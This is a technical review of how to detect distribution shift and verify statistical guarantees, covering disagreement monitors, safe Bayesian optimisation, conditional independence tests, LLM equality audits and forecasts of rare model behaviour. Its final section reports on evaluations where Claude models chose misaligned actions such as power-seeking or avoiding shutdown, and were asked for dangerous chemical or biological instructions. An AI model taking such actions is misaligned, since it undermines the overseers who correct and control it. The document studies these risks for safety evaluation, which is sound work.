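| Photographs from a re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 33%, 52%, 74% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 42%, 62%, 89% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
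| Heart patients from other health systems (UCI) | 15%, 51%, 98% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

The Detectron's advantage is greatest with very small batches. The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues makes the gap between D3M and the Detectron look smaller than it is. They ran D3M at a 10% significance level, but the rates they list for the Detectron match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at the 5% level for its weaker version, which doesn't use entropy. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

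Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did much worse on other age groups, and both D3M and the other methods detected this.

Disagreement is an imperfect sign of error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised D3M's chance of detecting some shifts that their disagreement criterion counts as harmful is only of the order of its false-alarm rate. This happens when the alternative models can disagree with the deployed one as much on the old inputs as on the new ones. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives then fit the training data.

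Disagreement between classifiers can also help estimate how high the error rate might be on new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a "critic", a classifier that disagrees with the deployed one much more on new inputs than on old ones. Suppose the deployed model has a 5% error rate on old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 15% of new ones. The bound on the new error rate is then 5 + (15 − 3) = 17%, plus a margin for sampling error. The bound is valid only if the deployed model's error rate rises by no more than the critic's disagreement rate does, which is 12 points here, and nobody can check this without labels for the new inputs. *ODD* (2025) refines the bound by accounting for how much the old and new inputs overlap.

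Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable one language model's answer is under a second model. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a wrong answer scored as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% using the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models on a trivia benchmark, however, the first model's own uncertainty did better, by 80% to 69%. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method flags individual answers and does not test for a change over time.

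### Can a monitor learn what is unfamiliar?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself a learning problem, usually called out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from familiar inputs, so the unfamiliar inputs might all lie inside whatever region it accepts. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove several impossibility theorems for this problem. They also give a condition that any learnable case must meet, and find practical settings where the theorems do not apply.

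This detector is better at catching unfamiliar inputs that are farther from the familiar ones. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 1 to 6, and the detector flags any reading more than 0.05 from all 1,000 sampled ones. It will almost never flag a familiar reading, and it will catch every unfamiliar one below 0.95 or above 6.05, but it will miss most readings just outside the familiar range, such as 6.01. With more data the hospital can shrink the 0.05 margin towards zero and eventually catch readings at any fixed distance from the range, although no single sample size is enough for every distance.

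Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must work for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size may depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and give algorithms and sample sizes for the learnable cases. Under that definition, a hospital with a fixed data set can't tell whether it has enough data, because the required sample size is unknown. A pointwise asymptotic level has the same drawback.

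### A changed response to a familiar input

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes the correct response to each input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption, and it is reasonable in some applications. Their example is a detector for illegal images, where legality depends only on the image, although the law could change.

When the assumption fails, monitors without labels cannot detect the change. Suppose the same kinds of patients arrive as before, but the return rate has risen from 10% to 30% at every reading. The monitor receives only inputs, whose distribution has not changed, so its power is no higher than its false-alarm rate. Ginsberg and colleagues note that without labels a monitor can identify only covariate shift.

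If the inputs stay the same but every response flips, a TDS learner does worse than give no warning, because completeness requires it to accept the new inputs. Its guarantee holds only because, when no rule fits both periods perfectly, the error bound includes a term λ, the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any one rule in the class can achieve. After the flip, a rule that was wrong on 10% of old cases is wrong on 90% of new ones. The sum is 1 for every rule, so λ = 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

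*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) later tightened the bound by removing a separate term for the best achievable training error, but λ remains. Stavropoulos points out that one generally cannot estimate λ without labels from the new distribution.

With labels from both periods, however, keeping every rule that fits gives a test for conditional shift. In the threshold example, the reference data place the threshold between 4.2 and 5.1. Suppose the recent data place it between 3.0 and 3.6. The hospital can then divide the readings as follows.

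| Reading | Reference period | Recent period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 | Does not return | Does not return | No change |
| Between 3.0 and 3.6 | Does not return | Unknown | Abstain |
| 3.6 to 4.2 | Does not return | Returns | Change |
| Between 4.2 and 5.1 | Unknown | Returns | Abstain |
| 5.1 and above | Returns | Returns | No change |

These verdicts hold at every reading, sampled or not, as long as the true rule in each period is a threshold. For a patient with a very high reading, the verdict is "no change", even if the hospital has never seen such a patient. If the class also included intervals, the hospital would have to abstain on this patient unless a patient with an even higher reading had returned in both periods.

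## First disagreement: what happens when the assumed bound is wrong

The kernel test needs a bound S at least as large as the true RKHS norm of each response. Setting S too low causes false alarms, and setting it too high makes the test useless. Supporters of shape assumptions object that experts can state only simpler bounds, such as a limit on the slope. Researchers who estimate the norm reply that they can set S from the data.

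Both errors are easy to produce in the earlier worked example, which has 100 samples from each period, all at one input $x_0$. If the tester assumes S = 1 but the true norms are about 1.8, the two means can be equal at distance 0.6ℓ from $x_0$ while the test reports a change there almost every time, as the test with the resampled threshold did farther out. If the tester instead assumes S = 10 to be safe, the threshold at $x_0$ is 2.06, so the test misses a true difference of 2 at the only input sampled.

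### How SafeOpt uses its bound

Safe Bayesian optimisation offers the most direct evidence on wrong bounds, because its algorithms act on confidence bounds at inputs nobody has tried. When an engineer tunes a robot's controller this way, each trial gives a noisy measurement of the setting's true score f(x). The true score must never fall below a safety threshold h. Sui and colleagues introduced one such algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015.

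1. Start from at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Fit the measurements so far and compute a lower bound on the score of every setting, $\ell(x) = \hat f(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, along with the matching upper bound.
3. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where L is a limit on the slope and d is the distance.
4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. Try the one with the widest gap between its bounds, and go back to step 2.

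If L is correct and the bounds hold for all settings at all times, every trial is safe. The factor β includes S, so if S is set too low, the lower bounds are too high and the safe set may include unsafe settings.

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, all implementations had replaced the formula for β with a heuristic, typically a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This removes the guarantee. To measure the effect, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. With β = 2, the bounds failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the bounds for at least one function must have failed in more than 80% of its data sets.

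### What understating and overstating the norm did

A failed bound does harm only if the algorithm acts on it, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a true norm of 10. In runs where they computed β from the formula, they allowed a 1% probability of failure. Final performance is the share of the possible improvement above the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved.

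| Rule for safety | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 (heuristic) | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| S = 2.5 (understated) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| S = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| S = 20 (overstated) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope and noise limits only | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

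When the norm was understated by a factor of four, the average violation rate was still below the permitted 1%, but for the worst of the 100 functions, more than 13% of runs tried an unsafe setting. The low average doesn't show that the bound worked, because the guarantee must hold for every function in the prior set, and an engineer has only one function.

Overstating the norm caused no violations, but most runs never started because the allowance βσ(x) was too large. SafeOpt can add a neighbouring setting only if the measured score exceeds the safety threshold by more than this allowance. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.01, λ is 0.01 and the permitted failure probability is 1%. After one measurement at a setting, the kernel bound gives an allowance there of 1.03 with S = 10 and 2.03 with S = 20. These allowances are more than 100 times the noise bound because S multiplies σ(x), which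 is still about 0.1 after one measurement.

Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs could not start, and there were no violations in a million runs, although the guarantee would have permitted 10,000, so the temptation to use a smaller β is understandable. Fiedler and colleagues object to doing so in systems where any failure would be very harmful. They accept that heuristics have worked in applications, and that a few crashes may be acceptable for faster progress where a crash does little harm. But when any failure would be very harmful, an engineer can't find a safe β by trial and error, since the errors are the failures that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

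They raise the same objection to estimating a slope limit from data, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe. The objection applies equally to estimating the norm during tuning, where the samples can also miss a narrow bump between them. An engineer whose estimate is wrong may find out when the robot falls over, but a hospital that wrongly reports a change, or no change, for the 34-year-old may never find out, because no such patient arrives.

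The basic approach is still in use. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) say it is common to model the unknown functions with a Gaussian process and try only settings that are safe with high probability.

### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

The last row of the table is for an algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues call Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It changes only step 3 of SafeOpt. Let y be the measurement at a setting x that the algorithm has already tried, and let E be a limit on the size of the noise. LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set if

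$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The true score at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so x′ must be safe. If L and E are correct, this guarantee is certain rather than probable. The kernel and β still help choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad choice of either can only slow the search.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, a tested setting scored 0.8, and the noise is at most 0.05. With L = 0.1 per unit, LoSBO treats every setting within 2.5 units of it as safe. If the true slope can reach 0.2, the score at the edge of that range could be as low as 0.25. With L = 0.5, the range shrinks to half a unit.

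In the experiments, LoSBO almost always started, never tried an unsafe setting and achieved more of the possible improvement than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. In most of them the noise was at most 0.01, and Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit, so LoSBO subtracted 0.02 at a setting it had measured, where the kernel bound with the correct norm subtracts about 1. If E were equal to the noise limit, a safe setting near the threshold could still produce a measurement below the threshold, and the engineer might stop the machine unnecessarily.

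LoSBO, however, requires an engineer to know L, the limit on the function's slope. To set it, Fiedler and colleagues computed the slope of each test function on a fine grid and multiplied the maximum by 1.1. A real user can't do this because it requires knowing the whole function. SafeOpt received the same L, so the comparison between the two algorithms is fair, but it compares the effect of a wrong norm bound with that of a correct slope limit. It doesn't show how often LoSBO would fail if an expert had guessed the slope limit. In the published version, Fiedler and colleagues concede that the exact constant is rarely known and that a very conservative one also inhibits exploration. They consider this unavoidable with any numerical assumption made in advance.

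They therefore argue for L on the grounds that people can judge it, because engineers often know something about how fast a score can change. The 2025 follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, contains no new experiments, but it names physical knowledge of the system and high-fidelity simulation as sources for L. It leaves practitioners to decide, case by case, whether either source is good enough.

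In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used the approach to tune the controller that steers a self-driving car along a planned path, with one lap of a test track per trial. Their version of LoSBO handles several safety requirements, each with its own slope and noise limits, and tries a setting only if it passes all of them. The tuning improved the controller both in simulation and on the test vehicle, and the car never left the track or violated another requirement. Menn and colleagues suggest taking the slope limits from a sensitivity analysis or simulation data.

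The test on the car gives stronger evidence that engineers can use the method than tests on random functions do, but little evidence that the slope limits were correct. A limit that is too small leads to a violation only if the algorithm tries a setting where the score has fallen steeply, and a single tuning session may never reach one.

The hospital could not copy LoSBO's rule directly, because the noise in a yes-or-no outcome has no small bound. If the true return rate is 20%, the outcome of a patient who returns is 80 percentage points away from it. The hospital would have to average outcomes over many patients and accept a probabilistic guarantee, as in the slope-based test.

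### False alarms from imperfect regressions

The second body of evidence comes from conditional independence tests, many of which don't require the user to specify a norm or a slope. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He and colleagues, 2025) studies a widely used kernel test that uses the errors in predicting the outcome and the period label, as does the generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters. The test multiplies the two errors for each record and checks whether the products at similar inputs tend to have the same sign, with a kernel measuring similarity. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case that treats all inputs as equally similar. If nothing has changed and both predictions are exact, the products average zero at every input. The paper proves that, with exact predictions and bounded kernels, one can build a test that has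 a valid level at every sample size and detects any fixed change as the data grow. The impossibility theorem of Shah and Peters therefore affects these tests only through errors in the predictions.

Even small errors of this kind can cause false alarms. Suppose the predictions for half of the patients are too low, by 5 percentage points for the return rate and 10 for the share of recent patients, and the predictions for the other half are too high by the same amounts. The product of the two errors is then 0.005 for every patient, even though nothing has changed. If the return rate is about 20% and half of the records are recent, the generalised covariance measure at a 5% level raises a false alarm about 6% of the time with 200 test records, 20% with 2,000 and 94% with 20,000. False alarms become more likely with more test data if the prediction errors stay the same size, so the test's guarantee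 requires these errors to shrink as the sample grows.

The simulations by He and colleagues used smooth functions, with no information hidden in late digits. In one, the two quantities being tested were a cosine and an exponential function of a single input, plus a little noise. The test used 200 records at the 5% level. When the researchers trained the predictions on 1,000 records, the false-alarm rate stayed under control for every kernel length scale they tried. With 200 training records, it rose sharply for some length scales.

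The length scale also determines the test's power. In these simulations, the dependence between the two quantities was positive at some inputs and negative at others, and averaged zero. With a very long length scale, the positive and negative dependence cancel out and the test detects nothing, while a very short one leaves too few similar records to compare. The paper therefore proposes choosing the length scale that gives the strongest signal relative to noise on the training data. But when the predictions are poor, the strongest signal may come from their errors, so the procedure can pick the length scales that cause false alarms. Using separate data for the final test doesn't prevent these false alarms, because the prediction errors carry over to new records.

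A version with three inputs shows how large the problem is. It used 200 training and 200 test records, a 5% significance level and a kernel chosen for power. The results are averaged over 100 runs.

| What the two quantities depended on | False-alarm rate | Missed dependences |
|---|---|---|
| The same input | 21% | 0% |
| Different inputs | 10% | 8% |

Sharing an input makes the two prediction errors more likely to coincide, which explains the higher false-alarm rate. Choosing the kernel for power slightly reduced false alarms when the two quantities shared an input, probably because the chosen kernel ignored the other two inputs. It could increase false alarms when the quantities had separate inputs and the predictors were badly trained.

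An experiment on photographs of faces tested whether a part of the face, such as the eyes, helps to predict a person's age once the rest of the image is known. The experimenters varied only the quality of the prediction. With a network pretrained on other images, the p-values stayed above 5%, suggesting that no single region was essential. They then trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region.

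These results weaken the case for avoiding a declared bound. A test that does not require the user to declare S still assumes that its regressions are accurate enough, and the user may not notice this assumption. The kernel test of Massiani and colleagues includes an allowance for regression error in its threshold, so S is at least stated and can be challenged. Sutherland cites several other tests that control the level over a declared class of smooth distributions, some at every sample size. All lose that guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the class.

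### Calibrating a test against an adversary

*Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (Pan, de Mathelin and Tansey, 2026) proposes measuring how badly a test can fail on data like the user's, then making the test stricter. The tests it considers look for features that affect an outcome once all other features are known. The procedure keeps the observed features but replaces the outcomes.

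1. Train an adversary, a model that generates artificial outcomes from some of the features. Choose the features and the response function to make the test's error rate as high as possible.
2. Resample the data many times, generate outcomes from the adversary and run the test. Since the adversary determines which features matter, every false finding is visible.
3. Find the largest nominal level at which the error rate against the adversary stays within the target, and use that level on the real outcomes.

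For example, if the target error rate is 5% and a test run at a nominal level of 2% has a 5% error rate against the adversary, the user runs the test at 2%.

Pan and colleagues mostly target the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. They tested the method on real measurements of breast tumours (300 samples, 30 features) and wines (100 samples, 13 features), with artificial outcomes so that they knew which findings were false. The table gives the actual false discovery rate of the generalised covariance measure before and after calibration.

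| Target | Tumours, before | Tumours, after | Wines, before | Wines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 22.7% | 8.2% | 28.1% | 20.4% |

Calibration brought every error rate down to the target or close to it. On the tumour data it overcorrected at the 20% target, where a less strict adjustment might have found more true features. Pan and colleagues also report a measure of power that counts as zero when the error rate is clearly above the target. At the 10% target, this measure rose from 13% to 18% for tumours and from 29% to 41% for wines.

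The guarantee holds only if the true response belongs to the adversary's class of functions, and only to the extent that training finds the worst function in that class. Pan and colleagues name the choice of class as a key limitation. If the class is too simple, the correction may be too small, and if it is too flexible, the test may lose power. A class that contained every possible response would include the codes in late digits, and by the theorem of Shah and Peters, a test calibrated against it could not have power above its level. The adversary's class is thus another prior set that the user has to choose.

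Like the resampled threshold, calibration can't help with the 34-year-old, because the adversary generates outcomes only for resampled copies of the observed features.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The experiments show that wrong norms and poor regressions do real damage, but not which kind of bound people get right, because the random functions came with known norms and slopes. Finding that out would require experts to commit to bounds before anyone collects the data that could refute them.

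Such a study could take many systems with inputs that are hard but possible to sample. For each system, experts would declare a norm bound and a slope limit, and an algorithm would estimate its own bound from the early data. The researchers would then sample a held-back region and check whether the response stayed within the range each bound implied. They would also have to record each range's width, since a large enough bound always holds but gives a range too wide to be useful.

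The count should be of systems rather than runs, because an average over runs can hide one bad system, as it did with the understated norm. If a type of bound held in all of 300 independently chosen systems, one could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of systems of that kind. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

When outcomes are noisy, the check needs many samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a return rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 740 patients at each input checked. It therefore makes sense to start with simulators and machines that can easily repeat a trial. But a good record there would support a hospital's bound only if the hospital's experts judge return rates as well as engineers judge machines.

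## Second disagreement: whether the guarantees reach neural networks and language models

The kernel and slope tests work for images and prompts as well as for kidney readings, with the same proofs, provided that the tester can say how similar two inputs are and state a limit on how fast the response can change between them. The disagreement is over whether, for a neural network, anyone can state a limit that is both true and tight enough to be useful.

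### How many samples keep every input close

Suppose each measurement runs from 0 to 1, and two inputs are close if they differ by at most 0.1 on every measurement. One sample is then close to everything in a box with sides of 0.2. With D measurements, the box fills a fraction $0.2^D$ of the input space, so it takes at least $5^D$ samples for every input to have one close to it. A regular grid of $5^D$ samples is enough. The last column of the table gives the smallest cutoff for "close" at which a million samples could be enough.

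| Measurements | Samples needed for a distance of 0.1 | Smallest distance for a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0000005 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.13 |
| 20 | $10^{14}$ | 0.25 |
| 100 | $10^{70}$ | 0.44 |
| 784 (a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels) | $10^{548}$ | 0.49 |

A single sample in the middle of the space is within 0.5 of every input. When each input has 100 measurements, adding another 999,999 samples reduces that maximum distance by only about an eighth.

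Even a distance of 0.1 gives a weak test. Suppose the return rate can vary by at most 10 percentage points over that distance. If the rate at x has changed by g points, the change at the nearest sample may be as small as g − 20 points. The slope test reports a change at x only if the change at that sample exceeds 20 points, so even without noise it is guaranteed to detect only changes of more than 40 points.

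A looser definition of closeness reduces the number of samples needed, but not enough. If two inputs count as close when their root-mean-square difference is at most 0.1, which lets some measurements differ by much more, inputs with 100 measurements still require more than $10^{39}$ samples. The kernel test has the same problem, because its error bound stays near its maximum at any input with no sample within a few length scales.

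### Few dimensions, or a learned distance

The usual reply is that real data have many measurements but vary in far fewer ways. If pictures of an object differ in only five ways, such as position, angle and lighting, then $5^5$, or 3,125, samples may be enough, however many pixels each picture has.

Gao and colleagues make a similar point about text. The language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{255}$ completions of 50 tokens. But they expect only a few tokens to have much probability at each position. That leaves far fewer likely completions, though even three likely tokens per position would allow $7 \times 10^{23}$. Their point also concerns outputs, whereas a pointwise test needs the inputs to vary in few ways.

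The reply has another gap for inputs never sampled, because a low-dimensional pattern describes the inputs that occur. The 34-year-old may not fit that pattern, and a prompt that an attacker writes to be unlike ordinary prompts may not fit it either.

Prompts also lack an obvious measure of distance. Counting changed words works poorly because a paraphrase can change nearly every word and leave the correct answer the same, while a one-word edit can change the answer. For example, one question in a recent benchmark asks how many coffee mugs in a picture do not have steam rising from them, and deleting "not" usually changes the correct answer.

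A better distance might come from a learned representation, the list of numbers φ(x) that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. The distance between two inputs is then the distance between their lists. The slope test is valid only if both the old and the new response change slowly with this distance. In particular, each system must respond in the same way to any two inputs with the same φ.

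A representation learned for the old system may violate this condition after a change. Suppose the colour of a picture's border never mattered, so the old network's representation ignores it. If the new version fails on pictures with red borders, two pictures that differ only in border colour can be at distance zero and get different responses, so no slope limit is large enough.

The condition does hold by construction in one case, when both versions use the same frozen representation and differ only in a final layer. An engineer can then compute a valid slope limit from the size of that layer's weights. When training changes the whole network, the engineer can still multiply the limits for the separate layers, but the product may be too large to be useful. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a distance, the limit is about a million. Even a change from 0 to 100% at a sampled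 input would then imply a change only at inputs within half a millionth of a unit of it.

### Asking the same question again, or in other words

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much language models' responses vary between similar prompts. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which makes 16 correct answers in all.

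The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got credit for only 85.8% of families. This drop could occur even if small changes in a prompt did not cause large changes in the response, because the stricter score requires both repeated success and success across variants. A model that answers every variant correctly 97% of the time has a perfectly smooth response, yet it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families.

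Two invented models show how little the headline numbers reveal about smoothness.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Families with 16 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five best models, average | About 97% | 86% |
| Only repetition matters: in 14% of families, every variant succeeds 79% of the time, and all others always succeed | 97% | 86% |
| Only the variant matters: 3% of questions always fail, each in a different family | 97% | 88% |

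The first invented model matches both scores even though its success rate is the same for every variant of a question. The second nearly matches them without any randomness.

The scores rule out the purely deterministic explanation for at least one model. If every question always succeeded or always failed, a model with 96% accuracy would fail on 4% of questions. Each failure could spoil at most one family of four, so at least 84% of families would earn credit. The lowest score among the five models was 80.5%, so some of that model's failures must come from variation between tries.

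Failures are also very unevenly spread. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and earned credit for 92.4% of families. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have earned credit for only about 70%. Some questions or families are therefore much harder for it than others. This is consistent with a smooth response, as long as difficulty changes little within a family.

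Measuring smoothness would require an accurate success rate for each variant, and the six tries per question that Faisal reports are too few to provide one. A question with a true success rate of 95% would pass all six 74% of the time and look the same as one that never fails.

The exam also overstates how often models fail on ordinary prompts, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. About 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the families include an image and 57 are text only, so images account for more than their share of errors. A tester who used one slope limit for both kinds of question would have to set it for the worse kind.

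Models are inconsistent between tries on agent tasks as well as on single questions. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that every model it tested as an agent solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives more direct evidence on rewording. It compared 21 models on questions in their original wording and in several other wordings. The table gives the median across models for two of the benchmarks.

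| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Original result differs from that of most wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 3.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 15.3% |

On GSM8K, the median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it got right in their original wording. Randomness alone could produce this figure. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each wording right would fail at least one of ten rewordings for 18% of questions. The last column, which is less sensitive to a single unlucky answer, suggests that on GSM8K the result for one wording usually predicts the results for most others.

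Those exceptions matter for a pointwise guarantee, because a slope limit must hold for every pair of inputs. A model whose responses agree for 99% of rewordings can still exceed any useful limit on the remaining 1%. The models also differ too much to share a limit. The share of correctly answered GSM8K problems that a model got wrong under some rewording ranged from 8% to 82% across models.

### Comparing a served model with a reference

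Model equality testing avoids the need for a distance between prompts by fixing the prompts in advance. Gao and colleagues compare the reference model's completions of these prompts with the served model's, using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(y,w)].$$

Here y and y′ are independent completions from the reference, w and w′ are independent completions from the served model, and k(y, w) counts the positions where y and w have the same token. The statistic is large when completions from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble completions from the other source.

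For example, suppose the reference answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the served model always answers "yes". Two reference answers match half the time, two served answers always match, and a reference answer matches a served one half the time. The MMD is therefore 1/2 + 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the served model also answered "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the MMD would be 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0.

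This choice of k makes the test powerful with small samples, but it cannot detect every difference. Suppose the reference model writes "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and the served model writes "A B" or "B A", also with equal probability. Two randomly drawn completions match at one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones, so the MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same answer.

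Gao and colleagues average the MMD over the prompts and reject the null hypothesis if the result is larger than expected by chance. They find the threshold by drawing pairs of samples from the reference or by shuffling the source labels. In simulations with 25 prompts, 50-token completions and an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. The simulations tested for watermarks (statistical patterns that make a text traceable) and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money. Power was much lower against the mildest form of quantization.

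They then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, at the 1% significance level. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the method less dependable. The test's power against quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% level. The paper also found that the MMD can be large between two copies of the same model running on different software, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a company has substituted another model. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power against the particular change they fear, and its false-alarm rate across different software.

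A pass is not by itself evidence about other prompts, because the statistic compares only completions of the same prompt. If the 25 prompts are a random sample of a user's prompts and a change affects 1% of that user's prompts, the audit has a 78% chance of including no affected prompt. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need 299 prompts. Even then, a change in one of the 299 would add only 1/299 as much to the statistic as a change of the same size in all of them.

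The audit shows that a model can pass on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Gao and colleagues retested 12 of the served models that had passed with Wikipedia prompts, this time using coding tasks and general instructions, and three failed at least one of the new tests. But the new tests also used completions of up to 250 tokens instead of 50, so they may have detected changes that were also present on the Wikipedia prompts but that the first test missed.

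Another of their experiments gives some support for extrapolation. They trained a Llama model further on code alone, and the test still detected the change on Wikipedia prompts with more than 50% power. Ordinary training apparently changes a model's behaviour well beyond the kind of text it was trained on. An auditor who assumed that every change spreads this widely could treat a pass on a few prompts as evidence about the rest. That assumption fails if a company sends only certain prompts to a cheaper model.

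Model equality testing thus follows the fourth view, since it compares responses to chosen prompts and requires independent samples but not smoothness. The assumption that a change to the model also affects responses to other prompts needs separate evidence. Researchers could make many known changes to a model, including some aimed at narrow topics, and count how many of the changes that the test misses on one set of prompts alter the responses to another set.

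### Forecasting the worst of a million prompts

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts before users send it a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad the worst of the untested prompts will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from the elicitation probability p(x), the probability that prompt x leads to a specified bad output. A prompt can have a small but positive p(x) even if the model refused every time someone tried it.

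They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with p. They then assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Extreme value theory gives fairly general conditions for such a tail. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

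Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

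| Prompts, n | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on several Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict what would happen with 10,000 or more. One set of prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. In another, the model was given different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong, calculated from the average error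 on a logarithmic scale. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specified harmful output | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability of harmful output | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tested prompts | 20 | 320 |
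| Highest probability of a misaligned choice, where tests had found none above 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

The tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large for a decision about release. Many forecasts were more accurate, though. With 900 prompts tested and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail method underestimated the highest probability of harmful output 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

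The forecasts use only ten scores, so they are sensitive to which prompts were tested. Even the best estimate of a tail's slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third. In the example above, one standard error in either direction moves the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to about 2% or 16%.

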